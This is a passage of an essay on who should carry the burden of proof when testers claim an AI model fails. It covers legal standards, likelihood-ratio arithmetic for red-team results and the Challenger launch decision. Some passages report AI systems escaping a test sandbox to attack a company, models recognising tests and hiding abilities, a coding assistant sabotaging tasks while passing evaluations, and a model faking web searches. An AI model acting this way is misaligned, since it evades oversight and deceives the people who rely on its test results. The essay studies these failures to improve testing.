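# Burden of proof in adversarial testing: what attackers and defenders should each have to show

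## What a burden of proof is, and why attack and defence differ

Adversarial testing means deliberately attacking a system to find out how it fails. Companies do it to their computer networks, and AI developers do it to language models, where it is usually called red-teaming. People dispute the claims that result from these tests, and somebody has to decide what to do before everyone agrees. A burden of proof is a rule that sets who must bring evidence in such a dispute, how strong the evidence must be, and who loses if the matter stays in doubt. Most of the vocabulary comes from law, where judges face the same problem.

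### One disputed output

In a hypothetical case, a tester gets a company's chatbot to explain how to make a poisonous gas from household products. The tester sends the company the transcript and demands that it withdraw the model. The company replies that the answer is harmless, because any chemistry textbook describes the reaction and the chatbot got the quantities wrong. A release board has to decide whether to withdraw the model.

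The tester is the attacker, which here means any party that claims a system fails, whatever its motive. The company is the defender, which answers the attacker and claims that the system is safe enough. A failure claim is the tester's claim that the system can fail in a particular way, and a safety claim is the company's claim that no unacceptable failure occurs within stated conditions.

Before the board weighs any evidence, it can ask the tester for the transcript, the prompts and the model version. The tester has the burden of production, which is the duty to bring enough evidence for an issue to deserve consideration. The standard is low, and Prakken and Sartor's *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* collects several legal descriptions of it, from a "scintilla" of evidence to enough that reasonable minds could disagree. A tester who writes only that the chatbot is dangerous does not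 meet even this standard, and the board can close the case without hearing from the company.

The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the judge, and the party who carries it loses if doubt remains at the end. Suppose two toxicologists disagree about the transcript and the board cannot choose between them. On the same evidence, the model stays up if the tester carries the burden and comes down if the company does. Something similar happened in the case that led to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005). The parents of a boy with learning disabilities disputed the school placement that a Maryland district had offered him, and wanted the district to pay for a private school. The hearing judge found the evidence close, held that the parents bore the burden, and ruled for the district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the same judge found the evidence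 evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on the party seeking relief, but remarked that very few cases end in such a tie.

The two burdens can fall on different parties. In a murder trial, Prakken and Sartor explain, an accused who pleads self-defence must produce some evidence of it, but the prosecution must then persuade the court that there was no self-defence. The release board could likewise ask the tester only for a reproducible transcript and require the company to persuade the board that the text is harmless. Prakken and Sartor also describe a tactical burden, which no rule assigns. Even a company with no duty to prove anything will probably lose if it doesn't answer the tester's toxicologist. People who say "the burden has shifted" often mean only this tactical burden, which can pass back and forth repeatedly.

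A presumption is what the judge takes as true until someone shows otherwise. The board might presume, for example, that instructions for making any poison on a published list are harmful. The effect depends on the kind of presumption. Under *Rule 301* of the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs most civil cases, the party facing a presumption must produce evidence against it, but the burden of persuasion does not move. Some other presumptions shift that burden too. The official notes to the rule cite a 1959 case under North Dakota law, which presumed that a man killed by a gunshot had died by accident, so his insurer had to prove suicide. A safety policy that says "presumed harmful" should specify which effect it intends, because that choice will decide close cases.

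Finally, the standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the three common standards in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about committing a man to a mental hospital against his will. In an ordinary civil suit, the plaintiff needs a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more probable than not. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Clear and convincing evidence lies between the two, and courts require it where more than money is at stake, as in deportation, some allegations of fraud and, after *Addington*, involuntary commitment. EBSCO's *Burden of proof* says that "beyond a reasonable doubt" is usually taken to mean 90 to 95 per cent certainty. The Court offered no figures and admitted that there were no directly relevant studies of how jurors understand the differences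 between the standards.

### One example against every possible test

A tester can prove that a chatbot fails by finding one prompt that draws a dangerous answer, but a company that claims the chatbot is safe must show that no such prompt exists. Even ten thousand harmless answers do not prove this, because the next prompt could still draw a dangerous one.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, put this in terms of mathematical logic. Let $R(a, w)$ be a check, which a computer can always finish, of whether the attempt $w$ breaks the program $a$. "The program has an exploit" is then a $\Sigma_1$ statement, $\exists w\, R(a, w)$, meaning that some attempt passes the check. "The program is safe" is a $\Pi_1$ statement, $\forall w\, \neg R(a, w)$, meaning that every attempt fails. If an exploit exists, anyone can prove it by presenting one $w$ that works and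 running the check. Showing that the program is safe requires a proof that covers every attempt, which no finite list of failed attempts provides.

An exploit proves that a program is unsafe, but Turing's theorem of 1936 rules out any general kind of certificate that would prove a program safe. A finite run can prove that a program halts, but no finite run can prove that a program runs forever, and no other method can certify this in every case. Kang and Kim prove that although a procedure that tries a limited number of candidates is always right when it reports an exploit, it will wrongly report "no exploit" for infinitely many unsafe programs, however good its guesses.

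They apply this to an event in July 2026, when agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped an isolated test environment and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said it had tested and validated this environment, but the agents got out by chaining previously unknown vulnerabilities.

The theorem has two limits. First, if someone knows a bound on the search, finishing the search does prove safety. A person can try all 10,000 codes on a four-digit lock, for example. Trying every prompt is infeasible, since twenty words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 already give $10^{80}$ combinations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accordingly warns that a red team's failure to identify risks does not make the risks low. Second, many useful safety claims are about how often harm occurs, not whether it ever does. Tests that find no failures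 are direct evidence about a claim such as "fewer than one harmful answer in a thousand". In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) finds that above a harm rate that can be calculated, a test record with no failures is stronger evidence than a single reproduced failure.

The asymmetry between attack and defence does not settle who should lose while proof is missing. One can argue from it that the defender should carry the burden, because an attacker's failure to find anything proves little, or that the attacker should, because the attacker's task is the one that can be completed.

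In the formal version, $R$ was a check that a computer can always finish, but "is this answer harmful?" is not such a check. In the invented dispute, nobody doubts that the transcript is real, but the parties disagree about whether it counts as a failure. One example proves a failure claim only if the parties already accept the test for failure, or have a judge who can impose one.

### What the costs of error imply

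The board can err by withdrawing a safe model or by keeping a dangerous one. Criminal lawyers call these errors false positives and false negatives, which *Proof at Trial* illustrates with convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty. A standard of proof accepts more of one error in order to reduce the other, and simple arithmetic gives the ratio.

Let $p$ be the probability that the failure claim is true. Let $D$ be the cost of acting on a false claim: lost revenue, lost use, engineers chasing nothing. Let $H$ be the cost of ignoring a true one. Both are costs over and above those of the right decision. If the board acts, it errs only when the claim is false, so its expected cost is $(1-p)D$. If it ignores the claim, its expected cost is $pH$. Acting is cheaper when

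$$pH > (1-p)D, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{D}{D+H}.$$

If the two errors are equally harmful, $H = D$ and the threshold is 50 per cent, which is the preponderance standard. If ignoring a true claim does 99 times as much harm as acting on a false one, $H = 99D$ and the threshold is 1 per cent, so the board should withdraw the model even on a claim that is very probably false.

In criminal law, by contrast, acting means convicting, and a threshold of 90 per cent makes sense if convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. At 95 per cent the ratio is nineteen. In *Addington* the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned similarly, though without numbers, that an individual should not share the risk of error equally with the state when his possible injury is much greater than the state's.

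The formula also means that the standard for one side fixes the standard for the other, so a low bar for testers is a high bar for developers. If the attacker only has to make the board 1 per cent sure that the claim is true, the defender has to make the board at least 99 per cent sure that it is false.

The formula does not supply its own inputs. The parties will disagree about $H$ at least as much as about the transcript, and a large enough $H$, such as human extinction, puts the threshold so close to zero that any story meets it. The probability $p$ also has to be estimated. How far a given test should change it depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is.

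### Who should carry the burden

The essay *Shifting the burden of proof* argues that developers should have to prove their models are safe. Some people who work on model evaluations instead treat a model as safe if evaluators find nothing wrong with it. The essay objects that a catastrophe would outweigh the benefit of having AI a few years or decades sooner, and that companies have more money, expertise and access than outside auditors. It compares its proposal to the U.S. Food and Drug Administration's requirement that drug companies run the trials and wait for approval. Its best argument is that evaluations may never become good enough to catch all the dangers, and that some models may have incentives to hide theirs. If so, treating a model as safe because testers found nothing gives companies a reason to hire the least able attackers they can find. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations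 for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also supports putting the burden on developers, who would document their evidence in structured arguments.

One serious difficulty, which the essay concedes, is that nobody yet knows concretely what evidence would show a model safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Addington* and refused to require that standard, because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might never meet it. A burden that no one can meet amounts to a ban, and people who want a ban should argue for one openly. The other serious difficulty is that the developer writes the argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls this motivated reasoning, and gives the example of a developer who tests hacking ability on tasks less likely to bring it out. The essay proposes review by a government body, which helps only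 to the extent that the reviewers can find what the developer left out.

The older rule is that whoever asserts must prove. *Michigan Rule of Evidence 301, I Presume* reports the Michigan Supreme Court's version, that the party alleging a fact should suffer the consequences of failing to prove it. Applied to testing, the rule puts the burden on whoever asserts a failure. This makes sense because the attacker chooses what to allege, a real failure leaves an example to show, and without some such rule anybody could take a model offline with an unsupported accusation. But it can be hard to decide who is asserting. Courts put the burden on plaintiffs partly because plaintiffs want to change the present state of affairs. In the week before a chatbot's release, the company is the one seeking change, since it wants to introduce something new and asserts that this is safe, but once the chatbot has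 a million users, the tester is.

Others would hold both sides to the same standard. A transcript has the same value as evidence whoever submits it, and a judge who demands near-certainty from one party and just over 50 per cent from the other will sometimes reject sound evidence because of who brought it. Civil courts come close to this position. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a dispute over overtime pay, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously defended preponderance of the evidence as the default standard because it lets the parties share the risk of error roughly equally. A higher shared standard can leave a case undecided. If attacker and defender must each reach 95 per cent, neither succeeds at a probability of 60 per cent, and the board must still leave the model up or take it down. Only a 50 per cent threshold closes this gap, and it is the right threshold only when the two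 errors are equally harmful.

The remaining view is that the burden should depend on the circumstances, either the consequences of error or access to the evidence. The threshold above is the argument from consequences. The argument from access is that a party should not have to prove facts that only its opponent knows. The textbook *Understanding Evidence*, in *Allocation of Burdens* (2018), lists possession of evidence, policy and probabilities as the grounds on which the law allocates burdens. Courts have not always accepted the argument from access. In *Schaffer* the U.S. Supreme Court called it the parents' most plausible argument but rejected it, because the statute already let parents examine the school's records and obtain an independent evaluation. In *E.M.D. Sales* the employees argued for a higher standard for an employer that controlled much of the evidence, and they also lost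 on that point. Disclosure can partly substitute for shifting the burden, but outside testers of AI models have no comparable rights unless a developer or a law grants them.

Justice Stevens (2005), concurring in *Schaffer v. Weast*, treated it as common ground that no single principle settles who bears the burden in every case. Assigning it by access to the evidence can easily give a different result from assigning it by the harm a wrong decision would do. The tester knows how he got the answer about the gas, and the company knows how often its filters stop such requests. A board that went by access would make each of them prove the part they know. If it went by harm instead, and thought a poisoning far worse than a month offline, it would put the whole burden on the company, including the part that only the tester can explain.

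## How much a failure and a clean test each prove

The release board needs a way to turn a test result into a probability that it can compare with its threshold for acting. It can use the likelihood ratio, which here is the probability of the result if the system is dangerous divided by the probability of the same result if the system is acceptable. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the system is dangerous after a test are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. For example, a ratio of 10 turns odds of 1 to 100 into odds of 1 to 10. A result that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1, so it is not evidence of danger even if it looks alarming.

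Kaur uses the ratio to calculate how much a clean red-team test and a single failure each prove. The paper is a preprint from the research lab of APIsec, a security company. Kaur posted it in July 2026, and nobody seems to have published a reply. Kaur claims no new mathematics, and anyone can check the calculations by hand, so the assumptions deserve more suspicion than the arithmetic.

### A clean test of 520 prompts

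Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model. Either it gives a harmful answer to a fraction $p_u$ of prompts, or it is safer and does so for a smaller fraction $p_s$. In the worked examples $p_s$ is half of $p_u$, because a 50 per cent reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The chance of a harmless answer to one prompt is $1-p_u$ for the riskier model and $1-p_s$ for the safer one. If the prompts are independent, the chance of $n$ harmless answers in a row is that number to the power $n$, and the likelihood ratio for a clean test is

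$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the riskier model fails on 1 per cent of them, it has a 0.5 per cent chance of a clean test, while the safer model has a 7.4 per cent chance. A clean test therefore divides the odds that the tested model is the riskier one by about 14. If the riskier model fails on only 0.1 per cent, the chances are 59 and 77 per cent, and a clean test divides the odds by only about 1.3. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where each bit doubles or halves the odds. The clean test provides 3.78 bits of evidence at the 1 per cent rate and 0.375 at the 0.1 per cent rate.

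The "evidential ceiling" of a test is the most that any single result could shift the odds on a fixed budget, and it differs for attackers and defenders. The defender's best result is no failures, which at the 0.1 per cent rate provides 0.375 bits of evidence from a 520-prompt test. Rescoring the same answers adds nothing. The attacker's ceiling is 520 bits, because all 520 prompts could draw harmful answers and each one would double the odds.

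A defender can prove more with a bigger test, but the number of prompts needed grows as failures get rarer. To shift the odds tenfold, a clean test needs 458 prompts at a failure rate of 1 per cent, 4,602 at 0.1 per cent and 460,514 at 0.001 per cent. Kaur calculates that if tests are limited to 100,000 prompts, no clean test can even halve the odds once the failure rate falls below about 1.4 in 100,000.

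### One failure in the same test

Now suppose that exactly one of the $n$ prompts draws a harmful answer. The ratio becomes

$$\Lambda_1 = \frac{p_u}{p_s}\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n-1}.$$

With the rate halved, the failure doubles the odds on the riskier model, and the 519 harmless answers push them back down. The balance depends on how common failures are:

| Riskier model's failure rate | Chance of a clean test (riskier / safer) | Value of a clean test | Value of exactly one failure |
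|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% / 7.4% | 3.78 bits for the safer model | 2.77 bits for the safer model |
| 0.5% | 7.4% / 27% | 1.88 bits for the safer model | 0.88 bits for the safer model |
| 0.1% | 59% / 77% | 0.375 bits for the safer model | 0.625 bits for the riskier model |
| 0.01% | 95% / 97% | 0.04 bits for the safer model | 0.96 bits for the riskier model |

A single failure in 520 prompts can favour the safer model. At a rate of 1 per cent, the riskier model should fail about five times in 520 prompts, and the safer one between two and three times. One failure is fewer than expected from either model, but it is closer to the safer model's number.

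The clean test and the single failure carry equal evidence at what Kaur calls the crossing rate,

$$p^{\times} \approx \frac{\ln(1/r)}{2n(1-r)}, \qquad r = \frac{p_s}{p_u},$$

which is 0.133 per cent for 520 prompts and a halved rate. Below it the failure is the stronger evidence, and above it the clean test is. At twice the crossing rate, 0.267 per cent, the harmless answers exactly cancel the failure and the result is worth nothing. Above that, one failure favours the safer model.

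Kaur offers this to correct critics who think safety benchmarks are nearly worthless, noting that at 1 per cent a clean test is worth 1.4 times as much as a single failure. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because at 1 per cent both results favour the safer model, and no failures is naturally better news than one. The range in which a failure counts against the model but a clean test outweighs it is narrow, from 0.133 to 0.267 per cent. Since one failure in several hundred attempts can be good news about the rate, an attacker who makes a claim about the rate has to report how many attempts it took.

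### How often, and whether at all

The tester with the poison-gas transcript may be claiming only that the chatbot can fail, not that it fails often. If so, the company doesn't address that claim by replying that one bad answer in 520 is a good record.

Either some way of asking will get the answer out of the model, or none will. A reproduced failure is expected if the model can fail. If it can't, the result must come from a mistake in the testing, which happens with some small probability $\varepsilon$, so the likelihood ratio is about $1/\varepsilon$. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, one reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model can fail by 100. A clean test has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a model that fails very rarely will pass almost as often as one that never fails. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, warned after a workshop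 on AI testing that people nevertheless often take red-teaming as a guarantee of safety.

The defender can still question $\varepsilon$. An automated grader may have misread a harmless answer, or the prompt may have supplied the dangerous details itself. Reproducing the failure rules out some of these mistakes, but a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the verdict on a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, matched the majority verdict over 20 answers to the same prompt only 92.5 per cent of the time. If a prompt produces the dangerous answer once in a hundred tries, a company that reruns it ten times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing that answer. A company's report that it could not reproduce a failure is therefore weak evidence unless it also says how many times it tried.

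A clean test can be strong evidence about how often the model fails, and it gives an upper bound on the failure rate without any rival hypothesis. The bound is the failure rate $p$ at which a test of $n$ prompts would have only a 5 per cent chance of being clean, found by solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. For small $p$ the answer is close to $3/n$, the "rule of three", which Kaur takes from a 1983 article in the medical journal *JAMA*. No failures in 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.58 per cent by the rule and 0.57 per cent exactly. If the true rate were any higher, a clean test would happen less than one time in twenty. This does not mean that the true rate is 95 per cent likely to be below the bound, because that probability would depend on what one believed before the test. A rate just under the bound would still produce about 5,700 harmful answers in a million similar requests.

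### What a success rate leaves out

Attackers often report a success rate, such as 90 per cent of attempts. To weigh it, the board also has to know how often the same method succeeds against an acceptably safe model. Kaur calls the two rates $q_1$, for dangerous models, and $q_0$, for acceptable ones. If a method succeeds 90 per cent of the time against dangerous models and 10 per cent against acceptable ones, a success multiplies the odds of danger by nine and a failed attempt divides them by nine. If the rates are 90 and 85 per cent, a success multiplies the odds by only 1.06. If the rates are equal, neither result is evidence of danger or safety. In a related complaint, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many rankings of systems and attacks by success rate compare unlike things or rest on poor measurements.

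This gives the defender a reason to want strong attackers. A failed attempt by the 90-and-10 method provides 3.17 bits of evidence, and a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 harmless answers to match it at a failure rate of 0.1 per cent. A clean result from a weak attacker provides almost no evidence, because that attacker would have failed against a dangerous model too. To tell strong attackers from weak ones, the company can have each attack a model known to have the dangerous ability and record how often they find it. Kaur says that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the resulting rate. The rate against acceptable models is harder to get, because somebody first has to establish that a model is acceptable. The percentages here are also illustrations, and Kaur did not measure them for any real method.

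An expert who sends a hundred messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial has to start over with a different tester or random seed. A company that reports the hundred messages as a hundred clean trials greatly overstates its evidence.

### From evidence to a decision

Suppose the board adopts the 1 per cent threshold from the earlier example. It sounds as if almost any accusation would succeed. But if only one such claim in 10,000 is true, the odds start at 1 to 9,999 and must reach 1 to 99. The attacker needs a likelihood ratio of

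$$\frac{1/99}{1/9{,}999} = 101,$$

or about 6.7 bits. A single failure in a test that compares one rate with half that rate can never supply more than one bit. A reproduced failure, offered as proof that the model can fail, will do if the false-alarm rate is below about 1 per cent.

The prior matters just as much to the defender. Kaur imagines a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay and starts from even odds. A clean test must then cut the odds by a factor of 100, which takes 915 prompts at a failure rate of 1 per cent and 92,097 at 0.01 per cent. If the regulator started from odds of 1 in 10,000, the model would pass without a test. A standard of proof has little effect if each side can choose its own prior, so the board should fix the prior, or at least make both sides state theirs, before the results come in.

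### Eight test suites

Kaur checked eight published test suites, with between 250 and 2,100 prompts each, against these formulas. A test needs at least 299 prompts for a model with a 1 per cent failure rate to have less than a 5 per cent chance of a clean result, and seven of the eight suites are that large. At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, the test needs 2,995 prompts, which is more than any of the suites has.

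Comparing two models' failure rates is harder than putting an upper bound on one. If an old model fails on 1 per cent of prompts and its successor on 0.5 per cent, the suites would detect the improvement between 15 and 59 per cent of the time, with AdvBench at 23 per cent. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take about 3,700 prompts per model. A developer who claims to have halved a 1 per cent failure rate based on a 520-prompt benchmark has probably not shown it, even if a clean run shows that the new model's rate is low.

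The audit uses only the size of each suite. Kaur assumed the failure rates, and two of the suites don't measure harmful answers. XSTest measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz.

### Where the assumptions fail

These calculations treat prompts as independent, but they usually aren't. Test designers write many versions of one request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how readily Google's Gemini models tell users what they want to hear, collected 8,830 responses by reusing 350 prompts. By its own calculation, those responses were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) likewise found that counting every prompt as independent systematically overstates the sample size.

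The usual correction for similar prompts divides the number of prompts by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the size of a family of similar prompts and $\rho$ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a clean test rises from 0.58 per cent to roughly 2 per cent. Treating similar prompts as independent can also help an attacker, who may find one trick, rephrase it a hundred times and report a hundred failures.

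Sometimes it is unclear from published figures what was counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts drew an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt. The card gives enough information to estimate the failure rate per prompt, somewhere between 0.33 and 3.09 per cent, but not the rate per answer, which is more relevant to users.

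The test prompts must also resemble those the model will receive in use, because a clean test on one kind of prompt puts no limit on failures with another kind. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This is limited evidence against the benchmarks, since they are supposed to resemble attacks and most of the queries came from ordinary users. No large public collection of real attacks exists to compare them with.

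Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to close this gap at OpenAI. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the later turns and had the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader counted bad replies in 20 categories, and after release the researchers compared the forecasts with real use. They compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts in the categories where both could be used. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for the prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. Its worst miss was on how often the model used the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search.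 The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2. The researchers mostly blame differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which the rule of three does not cover.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It classed at least 98.9 per cent of the runs from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.38 per cent of real conversations. A model may recognise a test without behaving differently, but if its behaviour does change, a clean result could be worthless.

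*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a coding assistant is equally likely to be trustworthy or malicious, and a malicious one sabotages 1 per cent of its tasks. After 1,000 clean tests, the odds that it is malicious fall from even to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a malicious assistant can tell tests from real work, it will behave well in all 1,000, and the odds stay even. If it can't tell them apart, then under simple assumptions its best policy is to sabotage about one task in 1,000. It then has a 37 per cent chance of passing, and if it passes it will sabotage about ten of the next 10,000 real tasks. Realistic tests therefore limit the damage even when they fail to detect a malicious assistant.

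A model's ability to recognize tests weakens the defender's evidence much more than the attacker's. If the model hides a dangerous ability during a test, the clean result is no evidence that the model lacks it. But if the model displays the ability, it has that ability whether or not it recognized the test.

### Failures too rare to see

So many people use language models that failures almost impossible to observe in testing will still occur after release, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate a failure's rate without waiting for it to happen.

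One way is to estimate how likely each prompt is to produce a dangerous answer, as well as recording whether the model passed or failed. Two prompts may both draw refusals, although one would get a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts and the other once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this probability for each prompt in a small test, then use the ten highest values to extrapolate to the worst prompt in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Kaur's ceiling applies to counts of failures, so when a test finds no failures, this method can provide more information than a count can. But the board has to trust the extrapolation and believe that the test prompts come from the same source as the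 real ones, which won't be true if an attacker adapts to the model.

Other methods steer the search. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, repeatedly shift their sampling towards half-written answers that look likely to end in failure. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimated probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, but only for very small models and only for a particular word or word fragment coming next. Their new method usually scored better when over- and underestimates were penalised equally. When underestimates were penalised much more, an older method that tends to guess too high could do better. The choice of estimator can therefore favour one side, so the board should ask whether a reported figure is more likely to be too high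 or too low.

These methods all need someone to say in advance which failure to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) instead bounds the chance that the next run will show a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. Statisticians have studied this kind of problem since 1953, for example to estimate how likely the next animal a biologist sees is to belong to a new species, but the paper uses more recent methods for sequential testing. These let a developer check the bound after every run and stop as soon as it is low enough, which would void the guarantee of an ordinary bound calculated for a fixed number of runs. The bound covers only the probability of a new kind of failure, so a developer could show that fewer than one run in a thousand will produce one without knowing how much harm it would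 do.

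## The Challenger launch decision of 1986

By January 1986 NASA had launched the space shuttle 24 times and brought every crew home. By the method used above for clean tests, 24 flights without a disaster are compatible with a failure rate of almost 12 per cent per flight. They are also evidence only about launches in similar conditions. On 28 January NASA launched *Challenger* in much colder weather than on any earlier shuttle launch. It broke up 73 seconds later, and all seven people on board died.

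The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, asked NASA to wait for warmer weather. The main record of that argument is the official inquiry's 1986 report, the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. Thiokol was the defender in an ordinary flight review and had to satisfy NASA that its motors were ready, but that night its engineers were the attackers and NASA's managers answered them.

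### The teleconference of 27 January

Thiokol built each booster in segments and sealed each joint between them with two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup. Gas pressure at ignition forced the joint slightly open, so a ring had to seal within a fraction of a second. In January 1985, after an exceptional cold spell in Florida, a shuttle flew with its O-rings at a calculated 53°F. Hot gas got past the primary rings in two joints, a leak engineers call blow-by, and blackened the grease behind them.

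On 27 January 1986 the forecast for launch time was about 26°F. That evening Thiokol's engineers in Utah presented their charts by telephone to NASA staff at the launch site and at Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist, argued that cold would stiffen the rubber and thicken the grease, so the primary ring would seal more slowly. If it sealed too late, the backup might not seal either. When someone asked him to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. Someone else pointed out that a shuttle launched at 75°F had also had blow-by. Boisjoly replied that he had inspected the hardware himself and that the cold flight had much more of it. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any flight.

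The engineers also had a bench test, described by Robison, Boisjoly, Hoeker and Young (2002). Arnold Thompson, a Thiokol engineer, squeezed an O-ring between two plates and then pulled them slightly apart to imitate a joint opening. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with both plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes. Thiokol estimated that in a real motor, the backup ring had little chance of sealing after the first third of a second. By these results, joints should have failed at both 75°F and 50°F, but most shuttles launched at around 75°F had come back with no damage to these joints, and motors fired on the ground at 47 to 50°F had held.

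Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, answered that the backup ring would seal even if the primary was slow, although NASA had officially classed the joint as having no backup since 1982. Mulloy also cited two laboratory tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, though not in a real joint. He objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the old ones, and that a 53°F limit might ground the shuttle until April. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled, but added that he would not recommend launching over Thiokol's objections.

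Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, asked for five minutes to confer, and the company left the call for half an hour. Thompson sketched the joint again and Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot, until each decided nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior vice-president, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision. Kilminster rejoined the call, said the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

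### Who had to prove what

Boisjoly told the inquiry that a colleague had best summed up the meeting by saying that NASA was determined to launch and that the engineers were expected to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. Boisjoly said a flight review normally required proof that it was safe. Lund said he recognised this reversal only several days later. Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly, he said, but that evening its managers had looked for a way to prove that the motor wouldn't work and had not found one.

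The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that it was impossible to prove that cold would make the joints fail. The two boosters had six of these joints, and five held on the morning of the launch, so a prediction that all six would fail would have been wrong.

No NASA rule required Thiokol to prove that the launch was unsafe. Since Hardy would not launch over the contractor's objections, Thiokol could probably have stopped the launch by repeating its first recommendation. Only the tactical burden of proof, the practical pressure to answer NASA's challenges, shifted to Thiokol that evening, and Lund mistook that pressure for a duty to provide proof. The Rogers Commission concluded instead that Thiokol's management changed its position to accommodate a major customer.

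The two sides also disagreed about which of them wanted something new, so the rule that whoever asserts must prove could not have settled the dispute. Mulloy thought Thiokol did, because it wanted a temperature limit that had never existed. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept arguing with NASA staff while his colleagues conferred. He understood that the motor was supposed to be qualified only between 40 and 90°F, which meant NASA was departing from the rules. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant. McDonald called this asinine, because such a large mass of propellant would hardly cool even after several hours at 100 below zero.

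The Rogers Commission's formal finding that NASA seemed to require proof of danger concerns Rockwell, the contractor that built the orbiter. On the morning of the launch, Rockwell was worried that ice on the pad might come loose and damage the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles. Its managers told NASA that they could not assure that it was safe to fly. The head of Rockwell's shuttle division meant this as a no, but NASA's director of shuttle engineering took it as a caution, and the countdown went on. The ice did not cause the accident, and the commission agreed that Rockwell had been ambiguous. Rockwell's statement would have stopped the launch if NASA had needed a yes from every contractor, but it had no effect under a default to proceed until somebody said no. Under that default, NASA treated Rockwell's ambiguous answer as consent, as it had the silence at the end of the teleconference.

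### What the flight records showed

The managers had considered temperature, but according to the Rogers Commission they compared only the flights on which O-rings had been damaged. Simonoff (1999) lists the 23 earlier flights for which inspection data exist:

| O-ring temperature | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–70°F | 10 | 2 |
| 72–81°F | 9 | 1 |

The seven damaged flights took place at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. The coldest and the warmest each had two damaged O-rings and the others had one, so on these seven alone temperature seems not to matter. But this list can only show how warm it was when damage occurred. NASA needed to know how often damage occurred when it was cold, and for that it had to count the undamaged flights too. All 16 of those were at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights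 would include the four coldest is

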